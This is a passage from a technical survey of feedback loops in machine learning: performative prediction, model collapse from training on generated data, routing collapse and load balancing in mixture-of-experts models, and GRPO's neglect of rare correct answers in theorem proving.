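Strong feedback can also make it difficult to find any stable model. If a company forecasts a single number and the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, it can find a stable forecast by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. This method does not work for models with many parameters. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which researchers do not expect an efficient algorithm. This is true even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular company's problem may be much easier.

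### What a stable mixture guarantees

When outcomes respond to predictions in certain ways, no model is stable. Schools in Wisconsin gave extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff, which made the actual chance jump at the cutoff. In an extreme version, every forecast up to 0.5 makes the outcome 1 and every higher forecast makes it 0. A model retrained only on the latest outcome will then alternate between predicting 0 and 1.

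Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by letting the company choose among several models at random. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the whole mixture produced. They proved that any no-regret learning method yields such a mixture. The company runs the method for $T$ rounds, keeps all the models it deployed, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$, and then picks one uniformly at random whenever it needs a prediction. On average over the data it happens to draw,

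$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta_t)\;\le\;\min_{\theta}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{Regret}_T}{T}$$

This requires no assumption about how people respond to the models. A no-regret method limits regret against every sequence of losses, including losses that depend on its latest choice. The only other source of error is the difference between the losses the company observes and their expected values, which averages to zero. In the extreme example, a model that retrains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest one settles near 0.5, the optimal forecast.

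The guarantee also covers several companies whose models affect the same people, and populations that respond to every model deployed so far. But it does not identify a good model, because in the right-hand side of the inequality, each alternative θ is evaluated on data that other models produced. Suppose the driving school starts with B and retrains on all its past data. It deploys B in every round, has no regret, and reaches a perfectly stable mixture containing only B. Every mixture of A and B is stable by this definition. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can have the highest possible performative risk.

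A company may also be unable to deploy as many models as a no-regret method needs. A large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo show that if the loss is convex, about $d\ln(1/\delta)$ deployments are enough to find a mixture of $d$-parameter models that is stable to within δ. With ten parameters and a δ of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, whereas online gradient descent could need on the order of a million. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the company can also average the parameters of the mixture's models and deploy the result as one stable model. Ordinary retraining can fail when the ratio is exactly 1.

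Accurate forecasts do not solve the problem either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a forecaster who passes a suitable set of calibration tests is also performatively stable under squared loss. It then describes an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and a number just above it can pass every continuous test to any desired accuracy, but has a squared loss of about 0.25, almost the worst possible here. Always forecasting 0% or always forecasting 100% would give a loss of only 0.01, because the event would almost always turn out as predicted.

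### A model trained on its own samples

A generative model can be trained directly on the text or images it produces. The components that compete for influence here are the model's modes, the distinct kinds of output it can produce, such as sentences with an unusual word or pictures of people in glasses. A mode's weight is the probability that the model produces it. If the next model learns only from the current model's samples, the feedback is fully self-fulfilling.

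Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses the simplest case, a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. If a mode has a share $p$ and the new training set contains $M$ samples, the mode is completely missing with probability

$$(1-p)^M$$

A mode with a 1% share has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 probability of not appearing in a training set of 100 samples. Its expected share in the next model is still 1%, because training sets with two or more examples of the mode offset those with none. But if the mode doesn't appear, the next model gives it zero probability, and it can never return.

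A mode's expected share never changes, so its share is a martingale, like the weights in the concert example at λ = 1. A mode that starts at 1% therefore becomes the model's entire output in 1% of runs and disappears in the other 99%, whatever the sample size. Larger samples only delay this. A standard approximation from population genetics, where the same process describes the random loss of gene variants, puts the average time to either outcome at about 11 generations with 100 samples and 1,100 with 10,000.

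Whether a mode is lost early depends mainly on how many examples of it the sample is expected to contain. If the expected number is one, the mode has about a 37% chance of being gone after one generation, 53% after two and 84% after ten. These figures are almost the same for a 1% mode in 100 samples and for a word that makes up one millionth of a million-word text. More data therefore protect some modes that were at risk, but rarer ones are still at risk. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) derives bounds on how many distinct symbols remain after a given number of generations. The bounds also closely matched the results for simple language models trained on Wikipedia text, although the theory covers only models that ignore word order. With a million samples per generation, complete collapse to one symbol would take on the order of a million generations, but rare symbols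 begin to disappear in the first.

The process includes no check for accuracy, so a mode can vanish by chance even when its share exactly matches its share in the real world. Riis also considers filtering the text before the next model learns from it. If the filter only favours typical text, the model loses all structure beyond its short memory. Filters that reward correctness or novelty, for example, can preserve some of that structure.

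#### Replacing data and accumulating them

Early experiments on this loop raised widespread concern that generated text and images on the internet would ruin later models. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises two of the best known. Alemohammad and colleagues found in 2023 that models lost quality or diversity unless every generation received enough fresh real data. Shumailov and colleagues showed that training repeatedly on generated data removes the tails of the original distribution, an effect they called model collapse.

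Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most such experiments discarded the old data in every generation, whereas old data stay on the internet. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. Each new model was trained from scratch on either the previous model's stories alone or all the stories so far, including the originals. When new stories replaced old ones, the loss on held-out original stories rose with every generation, and by the eighth the generated text contained invented words. When stories accumulated, the loss stayed the same or fell. Models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories also deteriorated, though more slowly than with replacement, so the larger amount of data was not the main reason accumulation helped.

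The reason is easiest to see in a model that estimates a single average. Suppose that estimating it from one generation's data adds a random error with a variance of 1. If each generation replaces the last, these variances add up, to 100 after 100 generations. If data accumulate, generation $i$ contributes only a fraction $1/i$ of the training set, so its error adds a variance of only $1/i^2$, and the total can never exceed

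$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.645$$

If the training sets are purely generated but grow at the same rate, generation $i$ adds $1/i$, so the total reaches 5.2 after 100 generations and keeps growing without limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the corresponding results for linear regression. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) traces part of this reasoning to a 2020 paper by Awan and Cai, which showed that fitting a model to another model's output doubles the variance of the estimate.

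Accumulation also protects rare modes because the original examples stay in the training set, but it doesn't pull a mode's share back to its true value. In the simple model that reproduces frequencies, a mode's expected share in the next generation still equals its current share, and accumulation only shrinks the random changes. With 100 samples per generation, a mode that starts at 1% typically settles about 0.8 percentage points away from that share, so it could end up at less than half its correct share or at twice that share.

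Low average error can also hide the loss of rare details. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. With replacement, the models eventually produced only one kind of face. With accumulation, they still produced both men's and women's faces, but apparently stopped producing glasses or accessories. The error with accumulation kept rising, though much more slowly than with replacement.

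#### Adding fresh real data

Fresh real data in each generation do pull a mode back towards its true share. If a fraction λ of the training set comes from the previous model and the rest is new and real, the expected next share is

$$(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{true}}+\lambda\,p_{\text{now}}$$

This is the same formula as for self-fulfilling concert forecasts, with the synthetic share of the data as the feedback strength. A mode can still be missing from one generation but return in a later one. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that enough real data prevents total collapse. Its guarantee that a model stays close to the first generation's distribution has a much stricter condition, which is that the amount of synthetic data grows only with the logarithm of the amount of real data. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, likewise distinguishes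 collapse from "degeneration", his term for what happens when each generation includes fresh data.

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, tested how well fresh data protect a rare mode over a few generations. In one set of tests, diffusion models learned to generate points on a plane. The rare mode made up 5% of the real data, and 40 of the 128 training points in each round were fresh, so each round had an average of two fresh examples of the rare mode and a 13% chance of none. The researchers added random noise to the synthetic points. When all of these points received moderate noise, the models had lost more than half of the mode's core, the region with its most typical examples, in 26% of runs after six rounds. When only a quarter of the points received noise, but twice as strong, the average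 variance was the same and the models had lost that much in 52% of runs.

Counting the examples that appear to belong to a mode can miss such a loss. Zhang and colleagues also retrained an image generator on small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise had made typical bags less typical, but it had also pushed images of other items across the classifier's boundary, which kept the total number of bags up.

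## Experts inside a neural network that learn only when chosen

Experts inside a neural network have to learn from the inputs they receive, unlike the fixed hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture. An expert with little weight may therefore never become accurate.

Language models split text into tokens, represent each one as a list of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. In an ordinary network, every token goes through the same large block of parameters in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this block with many separate ones, the experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the network store a lot of knowledge without using all of its parameters on every token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion per token. In each of its 48 layers, the router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token.

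The router is usually very simple. As *RouterInterp* (2026) describes it, the router multiplies the token's representation $x$ by a matrix of learned numbers to get a score $h_i(x)$ for each expert. The softmax function, which language models also use to turn scores into probabilities for their next token, then converts these scores into weights that add up to one:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{h_j(x)}}$$

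Under soft routing, every expert processes the token and the layer averages their outputs using these weights. Large models save computation with top-k routing, which runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, softmax gives them weights of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Top-2 routing runs only the first two, so the expert with 9% has no effect on the output.

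### How a small lead grows

Training compares the network's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters that contributed to the prediction, so an expert that did not run gets no adjustment. Hou and Yurtsever (2026) describe the resulting loop in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*. Experts that happen to receive slightly more tokens early on get more training, become better at processing those tokens, and so receive even more of them. In the outcome, known as routing collapse, a few experts process nearly all the tokens and the rest stay poorly trained. This feedback is self-fulfilling, but it works by changing the components themselves, whereas a concert forecast changes ticket sales.

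An expert can gain its first lead over the others from the random starting parameters. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, found that an untrained router spreads tokens widely if their representations are varied, but sends most tokens to the same experts if the representations are all similar, as can happen in deep networks.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, use a simple model to show how such a lead can grow. Let $p_k$ be the routing probability of expert $k$ and $\kappa_k$ its skill. Skill grows at a rate $\alpha p_k$, and the expert's loss falls by $c$ for each unit of skill. The router shifts probability towards experts with lower losses according to the replicator equation, which has the same form as Bayes' rule. For two experts, this gives

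$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \beta c\,(\kappa_1-\kappa_2), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(\kappa_1-\kappa_2) = \alpha\,(p_1-p_2)$$

where β is the speed at which the router adapts. Li and colleagues proved that if expert 1 starts with more than half of the probability and at least as much skill, its probability tends to one. While $p_1$ is above one half, the skill gap widens. The wider gap raises $p_1$ further, so $p_1$ can never fall back to one half. The log odds grow at least as fast as the square of time, whereas those between two fixed hypotheses grow only in proportion to time.

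If all the constants are 1 and the experts start with equal skill, a split of 51% to 49% becomes 99% to 1% after about 8 units of time. A split of 50.1% to 49.9% takes about 11 units to get there. Making the initial lead ten times smaller makes the collapse take only about 40% longer.

The two experts in this model are identical apart from the first one's initial lead, so the second would have become just as good with the same training. Its poor record is an accurate measure of its current skill but not of what it could have learned. The model exaggerates the effect in one respect, because skill grows without limit. If training had diminishing returns, the second expert might catch up before its probability of being chosen became negligible.

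Collapse happens in practice. Li and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an existing language model, on mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks. They gave it eight experts and a router that sent each example to one of them. When the router learned only from the classification loss, it ended up sending nearly every example to a single expert in 17 of 25 runs.

### When an even split becomes unstable

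The loop does not always end in collapse, because something may pull the experts' scores back together. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, calculates how strong the reinforcement has to be to overcome this pull. Each of two experts has a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities after dividing them by a temperature $T$. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Every time the router selects an expert, that expert's score rises by an amount proportional to $a$. Both scores also decay towards zero at a rate γ. If the steps are small, the difference between the scores, $y$, follows

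$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a\tanh\frac{y}{2T} - \gamma y + h$$

The hyperbolic tangent equals the difference between the two routing probabilities. The last term, $h$, is a constant advantage for the first expert, such as data that suit it better.

Suppose first that $h$ is zero. When $y$ is small, reinforcement widens the gap at a rate of $a/2T$ and decay closes it at a rate of γ. An even split is therefore stable if $a$ is at most $2\gamma T$. Above that value, any small difference grows until one expert dominates.

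With γ = 0.1 and $T$ = 1, the threshold is 0.2. If $a$ is 0.3, the gap $y$ grows to about 2.58, where $0.3\tanh(y/2) = 0.1y$. The router then sends about 93% of tokens to one expert, determined at random, and 7% to the other. The weaker expert survives here because decay limits the leading expert's score.

Now suppose that the suppressed expert gains a constant advantage. Kiselev derived the size of advantage needed to overturn the existing split:

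$$H = 2\gamma T\,(\sinh q\cosh q - q), \qquad q = \operatorname{arcosh}\sqrt{\frac{a}{2\gamma T}}$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.658 and $H$ is about 0.042. With an advantage of 0.03, the suppressed expert's share rises only from 7% to about 12%. It would have to reach about 34% by some other means before the feedback favoured it. If the two experts had started with equal shares, the same advantage would have made it the leader.

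When the advantage passes 0.042, the old split can no longer hold, and the leader's share drops rapidly from about 79% until the formerly suppressed expert has 96%. If the advantage is then removed, the new leader still keeps 93%, and its rival would need an advantage of more than 0.042 to regain the lead. The same conditions can therefore produce opposite splits depending on which expert led before, an effect called hysteresis. Kiselev also found hysteresis in a simulated router that processed tokens in batches, over a range of advantages close to the one the formula predicts.

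In the model, an expert's score rises whenever the router selects it, however well it performs, so the score measures influence rather than accuracy. The model can show how a better expert gets stuck behind a worse one, but not how often this happens in real networks. With $N$ experts, the even split becomes unstable when $a$ exceeds $N\gamma T$. Kiselev notes that this calculation covers only small departures from an even split and doesn't determine which experts would come to dominate.

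### How long recovery takes

Even if a suppressed expert becomes the better choice, ordinary training may be slow to raise its share. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analysed this for soft routing. Training adjusts each score in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that score. For two experts, the probability $p$ of the suppressed one then follows

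$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta$$

where Δ measures how much the loss would fall if probability shifted towards it. The factor $p(1-p)$ appears twice, for two reasons. An expert with a small share barely affects the output, so the loss hardly depends on its score. And when its score does change, softmax turns that into only a small change in probability. At a probability of 1%, the expert gains probability about 640 times more slowly than it would at 50% with the same advantage.

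Other update rules remove one or both of these factors. The table shows how long an expert takes to reach 50% if Δ stays at 1.

| Starting probability | Gradient steps on scores | Replicator equation | Gradient steps on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 5,009 | 9.2 | 1.0 |

For a starting probability of ε, these times grow like $1/\varepsilon$, grow like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, or stay bounded. The logarithmic growth in the middle column also applies to Bayes' rule and the betting market, where a trader with 0.1% of the wealth had to make up 6.9 nats. A low starting weight causes a much longer delay when the router is trained by gradient steps on its scores. Practical methods such as AdamW rescale gradients, which can shorten or lengthen these times.

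With more than two experts, recovery can be faster, because lowering a dominant expert's score raises the probabilities of all the others, including one whose own score hasn't changed. Xu and colleagues found that a suppressed expert can recover in logarithmic time if the experts with the most weight are also the ones for which reducing the weight would lower the loss most. This can happen even if the suppressed expert is no better than the average of its rivals.

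#### Experts that keep learning

These calculations assume that the advantage Δ is constant, but real experts learn while the router adapts. In Xu and colleagues' model, an expert learns at a speed proportional to its share, so one with 1% learns 99 times more slowly than a rival with 99%. Xu and colleagues proved that the weaker expert still doesn't vanish if routing is soft, all experts are trained toward the same target, the loss is the squared error, and training can move each expert's output freely in any direction.

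The experts' combined error then shrinks exponentially. Every change in the scores depends on that error, so the scores can move only a finite distance in total. Softmax assigns a positive probability to every finite score, so every expert ends with a positive share. If the experts could not learn, some of their shares could tend to zero.

This guarantee ensures that each expert survives, but not that it keeps much influence. If two experts start with equal probabilities and learn as fast as the router, and the initial error and the overall size of their outputs are both 1, the proven lower limit on each share is about six in a million. The actual shares may be much larger, but an expert near the limit would have no practical effect. Competition ends in this model because the combined output reaches the target, whichever expert contributed most. The proof doesn't cover a language model, which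 has many different targets and never reaches zero error. If the experts learn slowly, a share can also stay close to zero for a long time before it settles.

#### Slowing recovery on purpose

Xu and colleagues also tested recovery in a small language model with six layers, eight experts per layer and top-2 routing, trained on news articles. In the middle layers, they lowered one expert's average probability to between 0.5% and 4%, then resumed training two copies of the model on the same data. One copy trained normally. In the other, they changed how the router learned from the news category in which the suppressed expert had its highest average probability. For articles in that category, they replaced the router's gradients for the expert and its main rival with the average of the two, so that the articles no longer favoured one over the other.

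Xu and colleagues counted an expert as recovered when its average probability was at least 5% at two checks in a row. They stopped after 1,024 steps and counted runs without recovery as 1,024. The average time was 796 steps with normal training and 44 steps longer with the altered gradient. When the model also limited how many tokens each expert could accept, the delay was 59 steps. The suppressed expert therefore recovered partly through the articles that suited it best, but the delay was modest and recovery often happened without this help. The researchers did not test whether a different gradient change of the same size would cause a similar delay.

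### What top-k selection cuts off

The theory for soft routing assumes that every expert has at least a small effect on the output. Under top-k routing, an expert can have a fairly high probability and still receive no training. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, give the gradient of the loss $C$ with respect to an expert's score $s_j$:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \mathbf{1}\{j\in S\}\; g_j\; \nabla_{y} C\cdot\bigl(E_j(x)-y\bigr)$$

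Here $S$ is the set of selected experts, $E_j(x)$ is expert $j$'s output and $y$ is the layer's combined output. The first factor is 1 for a selected expert and 0 for any other. For a selected expert, the rest of the formula measures whether moving the combined output towards that expert's output would lower the loss. An expert that always ranks ninth when the router picks eight gets a gradient of exactly zero, so the loss doesn't train the router to raise that expert's score, and the expert learns nothing.

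An excluded expert can start learning again if another expert's score falls, or if earlier layers change a token's representation enough to alter the ranking. An expert with a low average probability can also keep learning if it ranks near the top for a few unusual tokens. But an expert that ranks too low for every token can recover only if something else in the network changes. Kiselev trained small models that selected a single expert and found regions where recovery was much harder than the smooth model predicts.

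Yoon and colleagues tested whether trained models leave useful experts unused. They took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems written by Qwen3-30B-A3B and, for each token, compared the eight experts selected by the final layer with 32 other sets of eight. They measured the probability that each set gave to the token that came next. For the 79% of tokens that were easy to predict under any selection, the usual experts gave 99.6% and the best alternative gave 99.8%. For the hardest 7%, the usual experts gave an average of 40.2%, while the best set gave 60.6%. The usual selection was best for only 0.8% of these hardest tokens, compared with about 3% expected from picking one of the 33 sets at random.

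Some of this difference arises because the researchers chose the best set after seeing the right answer. With 32 alternatives, one will often do better by chance, and a router can't identify that one in advance. But Yoon and colleagues also improved the model's results on competition mathematics problems by retraining the final layer's router to choose better sets of experts. They changed nothing else, and that router holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. So the model already contained some accurate combinations of experts that the router had not learned to use. The training loss measures only the experts that ran, so this is partial scoring, as in the courier example.

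### Algorithms that keep experts in use

Developers usually prevent routing collapse by adding a second form of feedback that favours underused experts. The most common method adds an auxiliary balancing loss to the main one:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha\,E\sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i\,P_i$$

Here $E$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of selections that went to expert $i$ in the current batch, $P_i$ is its average softmax probability, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts, the penalty is α if $f_i$ and $P_i$ are 25% for each expert. It rises to 2.08α if both are 70% for one expert and 10% for each of the others. The fraction $f_i$ is a count, so it has no useful gradient, and training lowers the penalty by reducing the probabilities of frequently selected experts. Since the softmax includes every expert, this also raises the scores of unselected ones.

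Hou and Yurtsever identify two weaknesses in the balancing penalty. It changes an expert's score in proportion to the expert's probability, so it has the least effect on experts the router has almost stopped choosing. It also can't fully remove an imbalance that the main loss favours, because its corrective effect disappears when the loads are equal. Training therefore settles at a compromise between the two losses, with a remaining imbalance roughly proportional to $1/\alpha$, where α is the penalty's weight. Raising α reduces the imbalance, but *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that stronger balancing can harm the main task when it conflicts with specialisation.

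A second method leaves the loss alone and gives each expert a bias $u_i$, which the router adds to its score only when choosing which experts to run. After each training step, the algorithm compares the expert's load $L_i$ with an equal share $r$:

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(r-L_i)$$

This method raises the biases of underused experts and lowers those of overused ones by a fixed amount η after every step. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised it with its V3 model. An expert's bias keeps rising for as long as it receives no tokens. If η is 0.001 and the expert's score is 0.05 below that of the last selected expert, it will be selected again after about 50 steps, even if no other bias changes. The bias doesn't affect how much weight the expert's output gets after selection.

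The fixed step is crude because an expert 1% below its fair share gets the same increase in bias as one with no tokens. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found that the fixed step led to much greater imbalance as the number of experts grew. Hou and Yurtsever made the change in bias proportional to the relative shortfall, which kept the loads more even than the fixed step in all their tests.

A third approach adds random noise to the scores before selection, so low-scoring experts sometimes run. If the noise follows the standard Gumbel distribution and the router picks one expert per token, each expert's chance of being picked is exactly its softmax probability. An expert with a probability of 0.1% would then process about 1,000 of every million tokens. This resembles Thompson sampling, which occasionally gives weak hypotheses control of an agent. However, noise also sends some tokens to unsuitable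 experts, and it doesn't stop an expert's probability from shrinking further.

In Kiselev's model, balancing reduces the effective reinforcement from $a$ to $a-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the strength of the balancing. In the example above, a $\rho$ of at least 0.1 would bring the effective reinforcement to the threshold of 0.2 or below and make the even split stable again.

These algorithms ensure that experts get some training, but they don't measure what an unused expert would have contributed to a particular token. Yoon and colleagues point out that balancing depends only on overall use. A router could balance use perfectly by assigning tokens to experts at random.

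### Loads in trained models

Balancing doesn't make the loads in real models equal. In *Congestion or Temperature?*, Mouzouni (2026) examined 14 saved versions of OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with 64 experts per layer that its developers trained with an auxiliary loss. In every version, from step 5,000 to the finished model, the busiest expert received between 4.0 and 4.4 times its fair share of selections, averaged over the layers. The entropy of the loads, which would be 1 if they were perfectly balanced, stayed between 0.905 and 0.922. The test used only 673 tokens from 50 short texts, so some of the imbalance may reflect their topics.

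The loads of individual experts may change much more before step 5,000. *UltraEP* (2026) found that they were highly unstable in the first 25 batches of a different training run, before the router had begun to specialise. Mouzouni's first measurement may have come after the period in which chance matters most.

Mouzouni also estimated the temperature at which a softmax of the experts' average scores would best reproduce their average probabilities. This temperature fell from 0.95 to 0.90 by step 25,000 and then rose to 1.08. The probabilities were therefore more concentrated early in training than a softmax of the average scores at temperature 1 would be, and less concentrated later. Mouzouni attributes this to changes in how scores vary between tokens rather than to a change in the pressure to balance. An earlier version of the paper described three phases of balancing, but Mouzouni withdrew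 that finding because the estimate behind it changed when the same constant was added to every score, even though adding a constant does not affect routing.

### Does even use make a model more accurate?

If neglected experts could become accurate, using them should improve the model. Hou and Yurtsever trained models from scratch with 16, 32 or 64 experts per layer and switched the training data to code halfway through. The table shows the results for 64 experts when the earlier data were books. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, and a lower value means the model predicts text better.

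| Balancing method | Load of the busiest expert (fair share = 1) | Experts below 1% of fair share | Experts below 25% of fair share | Perplexity on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 16% | 45% | 3.30 |
| Auxiliary loss | 2.3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.29 |
| Bias with fixed steps | 1.8 | 0% | 0% | 3.31 |
| Bias with proportional steps | 1.4 | 0% | 0% | 3.30 |

Without balancing, nearly half of the experts were badly undertrained, yet the model predicted code as well as it did with balancing. In the other settings, 5% to 24% of experts were almost unused, again with little difference in perplexity. Hou and Yurtsever ran each unbalanced model only once, and the models were small. Neglected experts might matter more in longer training on harder data.

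Balancing helped when no single expert could solve the task alone. Kiselev trained a model with two very small experts to recognise handwritten digits and gave one a built-in advantage in routing. Without balancing, a larger advantage led to more uneven use and lower accuracy. Balancing kept the loads closer to equal, and accuracy did not drop in the same way. Kiselev notes that a larger expert could solve the task alone, so collapse would hardly matter.

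Li and colleagues found that spreading the load evenly across experts does not necessarily produce useful specialisation. They tested two larger language models, keeping the original parameters fixed. Average accuracy was 75.9% when the router learned only from the task loss. Two balancing losses cut the variance of the loads by about 70%, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 75.6% and 75.7%, and the experts were hardly more specialised by task. Li and colleagues' own method rewards the router for grouping examples that would change an expert's parameters in similar directions. It raised accuracy to 77.0%, although the loads were less even than with either balancing loss. In the earlier RoBERTa test, 17 of 25 runs collapsed with task loss alone, but only one collapsed with this method.

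Some comparisons depend on how researchers measure the balance of load across experts. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 256 experts. After 500 billion tokens, adding a new balancing term reduced the worst overload (load above the average) within small batches from 5.1 to 4.2 times the average load. Over larger batches, it rose from 0.44 to 0.63 times the average. Average accuracy on the test questions was almost the same, at 48.3% and 48.6%.

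#### Side effects

Balancing expert use over small batches can prevent specialisation. If a batch contains only a few documents, the router has to spread each document's tokens over many experts to use them equally, even if a few experts would suit the whole document. *EMO* (2026) found that this conflicted with its aim of using a consistent group of experts for each document and made training unstable. It instead balanced use over a larger and more varied set of documents, so that different groups of experts could specialise in different subjects.

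*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), also by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, suggests a reason for the problem. Tokens with similar representations tend to go to the same experts, so a router can use experts more evenly by filtering out whatever the tokens in a batch have in common. In a batch of chemistry texts, that could include their subject. The paper proves a version of this for a simplified balancing loss. It offers the result as a possible explanation for Qiu and colleagues' earlier finding that models balanced over small batches used much the same experts for every topic.

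Forcing tokens onto neglected experts can also make a model forget. Hou and Yurtsever continued to train the finished OLMoE model on code. All methods improved its perplexity on code from 2.40 to about 2.19. On its earlier training data, perplexity rose from 5.46 to about 7.2 with no balancing or with the auxiliary loss, and to about 7.4 with the bias methods. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 55% to about 50% in the first two cases and to 46% with the bias methods. Hou and Yurtsever think the bias methods sent code to experts that had specialised in other subjects, and that training on code overwrote some of what those experts had learned. If so, a low weight helped these experts stay accurate, because training then changed little of the useful things they had already learned.

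## Rare correct answers when a language model trains on its own attempts

Training can also fail to reinforce a correct answer that a language model rarely gives. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. The components here are the possible answers to a problem. The model doesn't affect which answers are correct, but scoring is partial because the program checks only the answers the model gives. Training is on-policy because every attempt comes from the current model.

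The most common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at a problem, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward with those of the rest of the group to get the attempt's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

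Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. A limit called clipping stops an attempt from contributing to the update once its probability has risen by a set fraction, such as 20%. Many versions also penalize moving too far from the starting model.

A rare success has a strong effect when it occurs. If only one of 32 attempts is right, its advantage is 5.57 and that of each wrong attempt is −0.18, whereas if 31 are right, each of them gets only 0.18. But a correct answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in only $1-0.999^{32}$, or about 3%, of groups of 32.

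### Why the rarest proofs did not gain

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) tested GRPO on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Training started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that could already prove many theorems. During training, the model made 32 attempts at each of 9,600 theorems, going through the list once. The paper then measured pass@N, the probability that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds, on 200 other theorems.

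GRPO clearly improved the results for 1 to 16 attempts. The improvement shrank with more attempts, and near the maximum of 512 the model without GRPO training did better. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds (pass@N) is $1-(1-p)^N$, so results at large $N$ depend on theorems that the model rarely proves. Raising $p$ by a fifth lifts pass@512 from 63% to 70% if $p$ starts at 1/512, but has no visible effect if $p$ starts at 1/2.

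He and colleagues ranked the attempts in each group by their probability under the starting model, then checked how often training had raised the probability of the correct proofs. The more likely a correct proof already was, the more often training raised its probability, and it almost never did so for the least likely correct proofs. He and colleagues call this rank bias, and they also found it in a small artificial problem with 128 possible actions. The GRPO objective doesn't itself favour likely answers, so they attribute the bias to how the optimiser carries out the updates.

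Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, gives a correct attempt less credit if the model was already likely to produce it:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1-\beta\,\frac{G-\operatorname{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and the most likely attempt has rank 0. Wrong attempts still get a reward of 0. With $G$ = 32 and the chosen β of 0.25, a correct attempt gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most likely and 0.99 if it is the least likely.

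He and colleagues also found that using each batch of attempts for more than one optimisation pass helps. The first pass raises the probability of likely proofs to the clipping limit, so later passes affect the rarer ones. One pass takes roughly 190 seconds per batch, and each extra pass adds about 70 seconds.

The untrained model solved 7,707 of the 9,600 training theorems within 32 attempts at each. A model trained with standard GRPO solved 7,860 during training. This rose to 8,008 with two optimisation passes, 8,023 with the unlikeliness reward, and 8,065 with both. The model had not trained on any theorem before attempting it, so these gains came from learning on other theorems. The last three versions also had a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. In a separate run, the stronger penalty alone prevented the losses at large $N$ but brought little improvement over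 the starting model.

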